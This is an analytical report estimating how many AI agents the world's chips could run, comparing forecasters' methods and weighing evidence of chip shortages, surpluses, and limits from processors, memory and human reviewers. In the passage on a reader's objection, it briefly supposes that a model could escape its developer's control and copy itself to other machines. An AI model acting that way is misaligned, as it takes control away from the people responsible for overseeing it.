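The high case has 12,000 times as many agents as the low one. Both are very unlikely, because each requires all five factors to go the same way. At Fable 5.2's prices, the present revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would buy 4.2 billion agent-hours. The low case gives fewer than that, which is hard to reconcile with the growth in hardware. The high case would require the owners of the world's AI chips to use them only to run a cheap model on short tasks. Even with ordinary contexts, running 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents all year would cost customers $14 trillion at today's list price.

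The middle case is the most useful for planning. Its 77 billion agent-hours equal the hours that about 37 million full-time employees work in a year, and that is a little over a third of the knowledge workers in the United States. The estimate still depends on the guess that one GB300 can run about two agents on a leading model. If a developer published how many sessions of its best model one chip serves, that figure would narrow the range more than a better count of memory or data centers.

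## Other ways of counting and why the answers differ so widely

Before anyone could measure how many agents a chip serves, forecasters had to estimate it indirectly. Some compared chips with the human brain. Others asked how many copies of a model could run on the chips that trained it, or compared a company's daily output of tokens with a person's. Their estimates range from about 100,000 to several billion, and much of that range comes from counting different things on different amounts of hardware.

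### Comparing chips with brains

The simplest method treats a worker as a brain's worth of arithmetic:

N = operations per second on the chips / operations per second in one brain

The usual estimate of the brain's computing power is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that this would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Other informal estimates run from 10¹⁴ to just under 5 × 10¹⁵, so the choice of estimate alone can change the answer by a factor of nearly 50.

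Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated OpenAI's potential workforce by a different method and used the brain as a comparison. Epoch AI, which published their work, put OpenAI's chips for running models at 480,000 H100-equivalents, performing about 10²⁵ operations a day:

10²⁵ / 86,400 seconds / 10¹⁵ ≈ 116,000 brains

The post rounds this to 100,000. The same chips would match 960,000 brains if each ran at its rated speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The lower figure accounts for the chips spending most of their time waiting for data from memory.

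The brain comparison requires no information about the model, which made it useful when no model could do a professional's work, but it is a poor guide now. GPT-5 probably uses 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the 10¹⁵ operations per second attributed to a brain would produce roughly 1,700 to 10,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 8 tokens per second. If a GPT-5 token were as useful as a token of human thought, the computing power of one brain would do the thinking of 200 to 1,200 people.

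### Copies on the chips that trained the model

A developer that has just trained a model owns or rents the chips that trained it, and can use them to run copies:

N = (training operations / training time) / (operations per token × tokens per second per worker)

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 project by Stewart Hunter and Taylor for a course on AI governance, reviewed estimates of this kind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can. In one estimate, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. At 10¹² operations per token, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson allowed each AI worker 10 tokens a second, which gives 300,000 workers.

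The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per weight for each token of training data, and running the model takes 2 per weight for each token it processes. In the time it took to train on D tokens, the chips could therefore process 3D tokens:

N = 3D / (training time × tokens per second per worker)

With Davidson's figures, D is 10 trillion tokens and the formula again gives 300,000 copies. Davidson then assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data, which would raise the number of copies tenfold each time, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

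Models have turned out smaller than Davidson assumed. Davidson's assumptions imply 5 trillion weights for GPT-5, while Epoch AI estimates that it uses 50 to 300 billion per token. For a given amount of training computation, a smaller model is trained on more data, so the chips that trained it can run more copies than Davidson expected.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor applied several methods to future models, and their results depend heavily on the model size they assumed. For 2030 they considered a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days, which implies chips with the computing power of 23 million brains. Another method started from ChatGPT's use in 2024, about 9 million tokens a second. If a worker needs ten words a second, that would support 680,000 workers. Holding the cost per token constant while training runs grow 10,000-fold would raise this to nearly 7 billion. A third method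 assumed that one company had 102 million H100-equivalents, but also that its model was 100 times the size of GPT-4, so each chip wrote only 2.56 tokens a second. At the same ten words a second, that would support about 20 million workers.

They also allowed for models that need more tokens than people do. If a model needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person, the same computing power supplies a thousandth as many workers. Overall, they concluded that the first AGI population would probably be equivalent to between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human professionals, and most methods gave estimates in the upper part of that range.

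A reader objected that the count should use all the world's chips, not only those from one training run. A company whose AI could do any remote job would turn computing power directly into revenue. It could outbid every other customer for cloud chips, then use the profits to rent more. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the chips would run AGI whichever company won. Thieves could also copy the model, or it could escape its developer's control and spread to other machines.

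Stewart Hunter and Taylor had argued that competition between firms would keep one developer from getting many more chips, and that a government would run its AGI only on secure machines. In reply to the reader, they agreed that a developer could acquire more chips over time but expected long contracts to slow this. They also expected only a few companies to be near the frontier, so counting all of them would raise the total modestly.

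Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting a growing share of the world's chips, as the reader expected, but the shift is slow, as the authors expected, because contracts that typically last five years tie up most of the others. Anyone with suitable chips can run copies of an open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro from the day of release. The world's stock is also the right base for a ceiling, because a ceiling has to hold whoever ends up with the chips. The training-run base is better for estimating how many copies a developer could start on the first day.

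Even for that purpose it can be too small, because final training runs take only a minority of a developer's research computing.

### Matching tokens to a day's work

Denain and colleagues started from what OpenAI's models produce and asked how much human work it amounts to:

N = tokens the company processes per day / tokens equal to one human workday

They estimated the numerator in two ways. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, 10²⁵ operations a day would process very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The other route multiplied ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages by an assumed 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for the programming interface:

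4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, so the figure is at least plausible in size.

They also measured the human workday in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by this gives about 80 million digital workers. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs to do the same job, since it may need more than a person does. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a workday. This gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

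The combined median is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI's models could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because they can do only some of the tasks in those jobs. The METR measure is closer to what an employer would want to know because it starts from finished work. But it covers only software, and other work can differ. GPT-5, for example, can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would think while translating it.

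The post describes the brain method's result as about 500 times smaller, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. A factor of 500 would fit a median of 50 million, and Denain and colleagues mention tens of millions of workers in their abstract, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier draft. The two counts also assume different working hours. A digital worker works eight hours a day, while the 116,000 brains run all day and supply about 350,000 eight-hour workdays each day. Measured in these workdays, the gap is only about twentyfold.

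Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), more than the 1.1 million that the post assumed. If half of that computing power ran models for users, the median would rise from 7 million to about 13 million. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled during 2025, so growth over the last months of the year explains most of the difference.

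### Memory bandwidth in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which a leading company automates its own research. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. For the scenario's compute forecast, Romeo Dean calculated how many AI researchers the company could run. AI 2027 bases this count on memory instead of arithmetic:

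copies per server = memory left for caches / cache per copy

tokens per second per copy = memory bandwidth / data read per step

The calculation uses a hypothetical 2027 inference server with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes at half a byte per weight. After a reserve of 1.8 terabytes, 11 terabytes remain for caches, enough for 440 copies with contexts of 20,000 tokens each. To generate one token for every copy, the server reads the weights and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, so each copy generates 720/16 = 45 tokens a second. A thousand servers would run 440,000 copies.

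The company could also run fewer, faster copies. If each group of ten servers shares one model and serves only ten copies, a step reads 5.3 terabytes and each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. The thousand servers then run 1,000 copies, so raising the speed 30-fold reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440.

The forecast picks points between these extremes. With 6% of its computing power, about 400,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027 and 1 million by the end of the year, the company runs the following:

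| | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, each | 230 | 430 |
| Weights | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |

The forecast's summary instead gives about 1 million copies at 500 words (roughly 670 tokens) a second. Both numbers are higher than those in the last column, so the difference doesn't come only from trading copies for speed. Total output would be 2.6 times as high. The detailed table is safer to quote.

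The forecast's hardware estimates have held up well so far. It put the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and sales figures suggest about 20 million. Its projection of 2.25-fold annual growth to 100 million by the end of 2027 is slightly below the 107 to 136 million projected from recent sales.

The hypothetical special inference server is similar to hardware that was already on sale in 2025. A rack of 72 GB300s has more memory than that server and 80% of its bandwidth.

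The forecast's assumptions about caches now look less accurate. It allows 25 gigabytes per copy for 20,000 tokens, or about 1.25 megabytes per token. Kimi K2.6, which compresses its attention cache, needs 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a context of 142,000 tokens, the median in SemiAnalysis's AgentX test, would take up only 5 gigabytes. A 10-trillion-weight model would probably need more than Kimi does, but the forecast may still have understated how many copies fit in memory.

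### A world count from early 2026

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post from March, applied a simpler throughput method to the whole world. It starts from 6 million H200-equivalents, assigns 60% of them to inference and assumes that a server with eight chips writes 3,000 tokens a second at its peak. After halving this to leave room for busy periods, a server supports 15 agents at 100 tokens a second:

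3.6 million chips / 8 × 15 ≈ 6.8 million digital employees

The post checks this estimate against revenue and electricity. At $15 per million output tokens, an agent working 160 hours a month costs $864, so the AI industry's $90 billion of annualized revenue would pay for 8.7 million agents. At 650 watts per agent, 10 gigawatts would power 15.4 million. The post concludes that chips are the tightest limit.

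This conclusion depends on a mismatch of units. The revenue figure counts employees who work 40 hours a week, but the chips can serve 6.8 million agents around the clock. Over a full week, the chips could supply the hours of 28 million such employees, more than three times as many as the revenue would pay for, so money would be the tighter limit. The post also treats input tokens as practically free, but cached input alone made up more than half the price to customers of an agent-hour on Claude Fable 5.

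The starting number of chips is also low. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so 6 million is less than a third of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the start of 2026. With 20 million, the same method gives about 22 million agents.

### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Date | Hardware | Unit counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, training run | about 2023 | Chips that trained GPT-4 | Workers at 10 tokens a second | 300,000 |
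| Stewart Hunter and Taylor, several methods | 2024 | Mostly one developer's chips, in future years | Human professionals | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions |
| AI 2027, memory bandwidth | April 2025 | 6% of a leading company's chips in late 2027 | Copies at 430 tokens a second | 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, brain comparison | October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | Brains running nonstop | 100,000 |
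| Epoch AI, token matching | October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | Human workdays per day | 7 million |
| 01.me, server throughput | March 2026 | World's inference chips | Sessions at 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |
| Li and Bye, leading models | October 2026 | World's chips from memory shipped in 2025–2027 | Sessions | 33 to 171 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | October 2026 | The same | Sessions | 1.9 billion |

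Much of the spread comes from differences in how much hardware each estimate counts. The AI researchers in AI 2027 use about 1% of the world's computing power. If all 100 million H100-equivalents in that forecast ran the same model at the same speed, they would support 60 million copies, which falls within Li and Bye's range for leading models. OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips were about 3% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. Scaling the estimate of 7 million digital workers on those chips up to all chips in operation gives roughly 230 million.

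Most of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from how fast each forecaster required one agent to work, or how much work they required of it. Dividing each estimate by the hardware it assumes separates this requirement from the chips' output.

| Estimate | Tokens per second per H100-equivalent | Tokens per second per agent or worker | Agents or workers per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
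| Davidson, GPT-4 | 400 | 10 | 40 |
| Epoch AI, token matching | 460 | 31 | 15 |
| AI 2027, late 2027 | 260 | 430 | 0.6 |
| 01.me | 190 | 100 | 1.9 |
| AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s | 720 | 30 | 24 |

Davidson's row assumes that the training chips reached 40% of their rated speed, the rate used in AI 2027. In the row for token matching, the 31 tokens a second comes from spreading the median workday of 2.7 million tokens over 24 hours of chip time. Forecasters' estimates of how many tokens a chip can produce, in the first column, vary by less than a factor of four, although the models and chips are quite different. Their estimates of how many tokens one agent should get, in the second column, vary by a factor of more than 40.

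### The disagreements that remain

Sessions and human-equivalents are different quantities, so the two counts can differ without either being wrong. Converting between them requires knowing how many tokens correspond to a day of human work, which is disputed. Epoch AI's two measures put the number anywhere from 240,000 to 8 million, a factor of 33. Testing more kinds of tasks could narrow that range, but the number will probably differ between translation and programming as long as models are better at one than the other.

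A GB300 counts as about 2.4 H100s by arithmetic and 2.2 by bandwidth, so the choice between the two methods makes little difference to this comparison. Both ratios are far smaller than the fortyfold gap between GB300s and H200s in AgentPerf.

The estimates differ more over how much hardware a leading closed model needs. Li and Bye's range implies one to five sessions per GB300, while the token-matching row, at 15 workers per H100-equivalent, seems to imply about 36 per GB300. But most of OpenAI's tokens in 2025 came from chat. An AgentX session that runs nonstop and takes 95% of its input from the cache still processes about 1.55 million new input tokens and writes 97,000 output tokens an hour. Together that is about 460 tokens a second, which is all that one H100-equivalent handles in the token-matching estimate. At one session per H100-equivalent, the 33 million GB300-equivalents in Li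 and Bye's calculation, equal to about 79 million H100s, would run about 80 million agents.

This result is in the middle of Li and Bye's range and doesn't rely on prices, though the agreement is partly luck. Epoch AI's first estimate of OpenAI's tokens ranged from 10 to 100 trillion a day, which would put the result between 40 and 420 million. GPT-5 may also be much smaller than Claude Fable 5, and new input tokens usually take less computing power to process than output tokens. Still, the calculation makes tens to hundreds of millions look more plausible for leading models than the billion or so implied by model size alone.

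Forecasts for later years differ mainly about the size of future models. In AI 2027, the best model shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion within a year as automated research makes models more efficient. In Stewart Hunter and Taylor's chip-based method, models grow to 100 times the size of GPT-4 by 2030, while in their flat-cost method the computation per token stays the same. These last two assumptions account for most of the difference between estimates of 20 million and nearly 7 billion workers in the same year.

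## Whether the ceiling is what limits agents today

Agents use only a small part of the world's chip capacity, yet AI companies complain of shortages. This is possible because most chips are doing other work or belong to companies that don't run the agents people want. Agents also need things other than accelerators, and any of these could run out first.

### Tokens in use and tokens the chips could produce

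Companies rarely publish how many agents they are running, so the best measure of present use is the number of tokens processed. In its May 2026 study of whether computing power is about to run short, Epoch AI collected three figures. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million a second.

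Meta's total includes both input and output tokens, and the other two very probably do too. Epoch AI's supply estimate counts only output, although the chips also have to process the input. To compare them fairly, we have to assume a ratio of input to output. For Google, Epoch AI assumed eight input tokens for each output token, because many of Google's requests are short searches. That puts Google's output at about 130 million tokens a second. The table applies the same method to all providers, using the three request lengths in Epoch AI's model.

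| Input and output tokens per request | Output in use, tokens per second | Blackwell capacity at the end of 2025 | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 560 million | 20 billion | 3% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 190 million | 6 billion | 3% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 39 million | 500 million | 8% |

Even with the longest requests, 8% of these chips could have served the whole world's traffic with a model like Kimi K2.6. Real traffic needs more hardware because some of it goes to larger models. If a tenth of the tokens came from a model that needs 30 times as many chips per token, the load would be 3.9 times as high, and 11% to 30% of the chips would be in use. The factor of 30 is the low end of the gap between Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in Li and Bye's estimates.

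An AgentX session that never stops processes about 31 million tokens an hour, so 5 billion tokens a second would keep 580,000 agents running. If use has grown tenfold a year since May, the December equivalent is about 2.2 million agents. The 33 million H100-equivalents likely to be in service at the end of 2026 could each run one agent on a leading model. Present use is therefore around 7% of that ceiling, or less if much of the traffic is chat.

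Most of this gap arises because customers' agents get only an estimated 14% of the world's capacity, enough for 4.6 million sessions. At a utilization of 0.5 to 0.75, an average of 2.3 to 3.5 million would be running. The chips reserved for agents could be nearly full at busy hours while the other 86% of capacity is used for other work. These estimates are too rough to prove that the chips are full, but they show that chips for agents could run short even when the number of agents running is far below the ceiling.

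### Agents' share of the traffic

*Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* reports newer figures from OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many models. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of data, released them in August 2026. Agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens a week and people 1.4 trillion, so agents accounted for 84% of the total. People last used more tokens than agents on February 6. In six months, agents' use grew 14-fold and people's grew 2.8-fold.

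Most of the agents' tokens were input that the chips had already processed. Walker put this cached input at about 70% of agent use, while the investment firm a16z, using a different measure, put it at over 85%. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and people's requests use no cache, agents' bills were about 1.9 times people's with 70% cached and 1.2 times with 85% cached. Prices are an imperfect guide to the load on the chips, but agents' share of that load is surely smaller than 84%.

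OpenRouter's data are good evidence that agents' use of AI models is growing faster than people's, but they can't provide a world total for agents. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's traffic, and its customers are mostly developers who favor open models. It uses seven behavioral signals to distinguish agents from people but does not publish their weights. A single program, Hermes Agent, accounted for about a fifth of all agent tokens. The two weekly figures add up to 8.7 trillion tokens, far below the 28 trillion given for the whole platform, so the split may cover only part of the traffic.

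### Signs of a shortage

By Epoch AI's estimates, token use was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to serve a fixed model 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, the time until use filled the capacity would be

t = ln(1 / share in use) / ln(10 / 3.4)

This takes 2.3 to 3.3 years starting from a share of 3% to 8%, and 1.1 years starting from 30%, which allows for larger models and long requests. These times become about 40% longer with the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity that Li later measured. Growth rates alone therefore point to a shortage in 2027 or later if every chip can serve users. A shortage in 2026 follows only if most chips are unavailable, for example because labs are using them for research.

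Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers would use if they used AI as heavily as employees at the companies that use it most. In a 2025 survey, 47% of developers used AI daily. If that share of the world's 30 million or so software engineers each used about 1 million output tokens a day, as Meta's employees do, they would need about 160 million output tokens a second, a third of the Blackwell capacity for long requests. The high estimate is 4 billion a second, eight times that capacity. It is based on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and it assumes that everyone spends that much on a cheap model.

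Employers differ enormously in how much AI they use. If all of Meta's tokens came from AgentX-like sessions, each employee ran agents for an average of 45 minutes a day. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said in an interview reported by 张, in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, that his 90-employee firm raised its AI spending from less than $100,000 a year in November 2025 to $11 million by mid-2026. At $25 an hour, that would buy each employee about 13 agent-hours a day. Patel also said that spending drops for a week after each model upgrade, because the new model needs fewer tokens, and then rises again as employees find tasks that the old model couldn't do. One research firm can't represent the economy, but demand per person evidently has a lot of room to grow.

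Usage limits are more direct evidence. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic made use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, when people in both Europe and America are at work, count more heavily against subscribers' limits. The restriction shows that Anthropic lacked chips at the busiest time of day. It is weak evidence of a shortage at night. It is also weak evidence that customers paying by the token couldn't get service, because subscribers pay a flat fee and limits are the main way to ration their use.

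Companies have also turned to unusual ways of getting capacity. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for data-center deals of only 20 to 30 megawatts, after a year of signing contracts for hundreds of megawatts or more, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026). A 25-megawatt site can power about 9,000 GB300s. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes startups that used to rent all their chips and now buy some because they struggle to rent enough.

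Rents for chips on short notice have risen too. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that the hourly rent for an Nvidia B200 rose in the three months to early December by about 40% in Ornn's price index, from $6.38 to $8.92, and by about 20% in SemiAnalysis's, from $5.52 to $6.62. Higher rents mean that buyers wanted more chips than owners were offering at the old price, but we can't tell from the rents whether buyers wanted them for agents or for training. The difference between the two increases also suggests that this market is thin.

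### Signs of a surplus

When Li and Bye published their estimate in October, they asked whether demand would keep up with supply or whether there would be "a glut of AI agents". Their question was about hardware that will mostly arrive in 2027, so it isn't evidence of a surplus in 2026. The first such evidence came within two months.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* followed with brokers' accounts of startups quietly trying to offload rented capacity. McKay (2026) summarizes the reporting in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*. One reseller is a well-known startup that earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main AI business, and prices for multi-year rentals have fallen considerably.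 Brokers see who is selling, so their accounts are good evidence that some companies rented too much, but they can't show how much capacity is idle worldwide.

At least one large chip owner has also lowered its price. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per hour, after Anthropic gave some chips back. The new price is still higher than Ornn's $8.92 for a B200, so the cut may only have corrected an unusually high price.

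New US restrictions have also freed some chips by stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely. The head of one cloud company told TechCrunch that perhaps a gigawatt of computing would return to the market, which he considered too little to cause a severe glut. A gigawatt is about 2% of the roughly 43 gigawatts that the chips in service at the end of 2026 need. That total is based on 1.5 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent sold before 2026 and 1 kilowatt for each sold since.

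The slowdown in spending is a more serious warning. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. People used more tokens, but spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the companies that use AI most were slowing their spending fastest, partly because cheap models had become good enough for much of their work.

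How falling prices affect chip use depends on why they fell. When a customer moves the same work to a smaller model, some chips are freed for other work. But if OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices to compete with each other, the same work still uses as many chips and only brings in less money. Phillips mentions both causes. Spending data can therefore show that customers may not pay for the next round of data centers, but not that the present ones are idle.

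### How one company can be short while another has spare chips

A spare chip helps users of Claude only if Anthropic can run Claude on it. Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights, so a startup with idle servers can't run Claude on them itself. It has to find a company to rent them, agree on a price, and prove that they are secure and fast enough. Anthropic may not want the servers if their chips are older and run large models badly.

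Epoch AI estimates that the five leading labs had well under half of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, so any of them could run short while most chips belonged to someone else. In the SpaceX deals, capacity moved in both directions. In May, Anthropic was rationing its subscribers' usage and xAI had more chips than it needed, so Anthropic rented the spare chips. By November, Anthropic was giving some back.

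Contract prices suggest that buyers expect the shortage to ease. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the annual price of one megawatt of computing under contracts of different lengths.

| Length of commitment | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about $40 million |
| 3 years | over $20 million |
| 5 years | $9.7 to $18.7 million |
| Cost of building the site, spread over 5 years | $8.6 to $11.4 million |

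A customer who needs chips immediately pays two to four times the yearly price of a five-year contract. If owners expected to find short-term customers at $40 million every year, they would have little reason to accept $15 million a year for five years. Owners give some discount for guaranteed income, but the gap looks too wide for that to be the only reason.

Much more capacity is on the way. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in advanced construction and due in 2027, on 40 campuses. It forecasts about 50 gigawatts for the whole year, roughly one a week, but does not predict a glut, because the shortage could move from buildings to chips. Most likely, chips in late 2026 are scarce for leading labs at busy hours and for anyone who needs them immediately, while some companies that signed long contracts have too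 many. The physical ceiling limits almost nobody yet, and the number of agents depends instead on how companies divide up the chips and what customers will pay.

### Ordinary processors and memory

An agent needs an ordinary processor (CPU) to test a program or open a web page. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the ratio of processors to accelerators now matters more to large cloud companies than ever. A typical server has one processor for every four accelerators (two for eight), while Nvidia's GB300 rack has one for every two (36 for 72).

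Whether that is enough depends on how many agents each accelerator serves. The rack's 36 processors have 72 cores each, for a total of 2,592. At AgentPerf's 57.5 agents per GB300, the rack serves 4,140 DeepSeek agents, which leaves 0.6 of a core for each. In a typical AgentX session, tools run for about 23% of the time. If each tool keeps one core busy, the agents need 960 cores. If each tool uses four cores, as compiling a program can, they need about 3,800, more than the rack has. The rack's processors also have to keep the accelerators supplied with work.

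Running that many agents therefore takes additional processors. Creative Strategies' *Secret Agent CPU, Revisited* describes separate racks of processors becoming part of the equipment that serves agents. Patel, however, thinks most of the growth in processor sales comes from companies catching up after years of buying too few, and he expects the cycle to be short. He expects the shortage of memory, whose price has already risen fourfold, to last longer.

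The shortage of processors matters mainly for cheap models. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Fable 5 implies one or two agents per GB300, which would give each agent at least 18 cores. Coding agents also often run their tools on the user's own laptop, which further reduces the need for data center processors.

Each agent's working environment also occupies ordinary memory, even when its processor is idle. Creative Strategies' *Memory in the Age of Inference* argues that concurrent sessions make both HBM and ordinary server memory a limit on capacity. Assuming each environment took 4 gigabytes, 75 million agents would need 0.3 million terabytes. The 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents would need 7.6 million terabytes, nearly as much as all the HBM that factories are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027. The same companies make both kinds of memory, so increasing production of one can reduce production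 of the other.

None of this makes the accelerator ceiling false. If several inputs are necessary, the scarcest one sets the limit:

N = min(agents the accelerators can serve, agents the processors can serve, agents the memory can hold, …)

Adding another input to the list can lower the result but never raise it. For leading models, accelerators are probably still the scarcest hardware. For billions of agents that each need little accelerator time, processors or ordinary memory could run out first, so the 1.9 billion figure is more likely than the others to be too high.

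### Access to software and people to check the work

Agents also need accounts and permissions in the programs they use. Many services limit how often one account can send requests, and some block automated visitors. More accelerators would not help an agent waiting for a login or a manager's approval.

The need for people is easier to put into numbers. Suppose someone spends m minutes checking the work from each agent-hour. A full-time employee who does nothing else has 2,400 minutes a week, and an agent that never stops produces 168 agent-hours, so one checker can keep up with

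2,400 / (168 × m) ≈ 14 / m agents

If a person spends ten minutes checking each hour of an agent's work, an assumed but unhurried pace, they can keep up with 1.4 agents. At that rate, checking 75 million agents would take about 52 million people, half of all US knowledge workers, and checking 1.9 billion would take 1.3 billion people. At one minute per hour of agent work, it would take 5 million and 130 million people, respectively.

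A shortage of people to check agents' work could therefore limit the number of useful agents well before chips do. This may be one reason Meta's employees average less than an agent-hour a day, though price and habit could also explain it. The checking limit is weaker than the others because companies can skip the checking or have other agents do it. An owner who accepts unchecked work can run agents on every chip, so the number of checkers is a poor basis for an upper bound on accidents.

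### Agents on personal computers and phones

Hardware missing from the count would make the ceiling too low, whereas a shortage of other inputs makes it too high. Epoch AI's sales figures leave out some data-center chips, such as OpenAI's own inference chip, Jalapeño, though OpenAI will have only negligible numbers of it before 2027. Personal devices are a much larger omission, since many of them can run small models.

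The table below gives rough estimates. The device counts are guesses at how many recent devices are in use, and the specifications are typical. Model sizes are based on half a byte per weight and leave some memory for caches and other programs.

| Hardware | Number | Memory each | Largest practical model, weights | Total bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1 billion | 8 GB | 4 billion | 60 million |
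| Ordinary PCs | 500 million | 16 GB | 10 billion | 50 million |
| PCs with large graphics cards | 20 million | 24 GB | 30 billion | 20 million |
| Desktops with very large memory | 200,000 | 512 GB | 750 billion | 0.2 million |
| GB300-equivalents shipped through 2027 | 33 million | 288 GB | trillions, across a rack | 264 million |

Together, the personal devices have about half the memory bandwidth of the data-center chips. With one session per device, they could run 1.5 billion agents, which is many times Li and Bye's range for leading models and not far below their figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

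Almost all of these agents would be weak. A phone with a memory bandwidth of 60 gigabytes a second could run a model of 4 billion weights at up to 30 tokens a second, which is fast enough. But it has little memory for a long context. With ordinary attention, as in Zhao and Liu's example model, 10,000 tokens would take about 4 gigabytes, most of a phone's free memory. Running the model nonstop would also drain the battery within hours. A PC with a large graphics card can run a more useful agent, but there are far fewer of these PCs than phones.

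Nearly all these devices have too little memory to run models that resemble the leading ones. The open model GLM-5.3, for example, takes up about 370 gigabytes, and only the last group of personal machines could hold it. Those machines would add 200,000 agents if each ran one session, which is less than 1% of the 33 million at the low end of Li and Bye's range.

Personal devices therefore don't push the number of capable agents above the bound through 2027, but they do if weaker agents are counted. A limit on accidents that includes weak agents has to count those on personal devices, since a small model can also delete files or send a foolish email. Capable agents will stay off personal devices only as long as capable models stay large. GLM-5.3 would have to shrink 25-fold to fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. That will take between four and five years if developers halve the size needed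 for a given level of performance every year, or a little over two if they cut it to a quarter every year.
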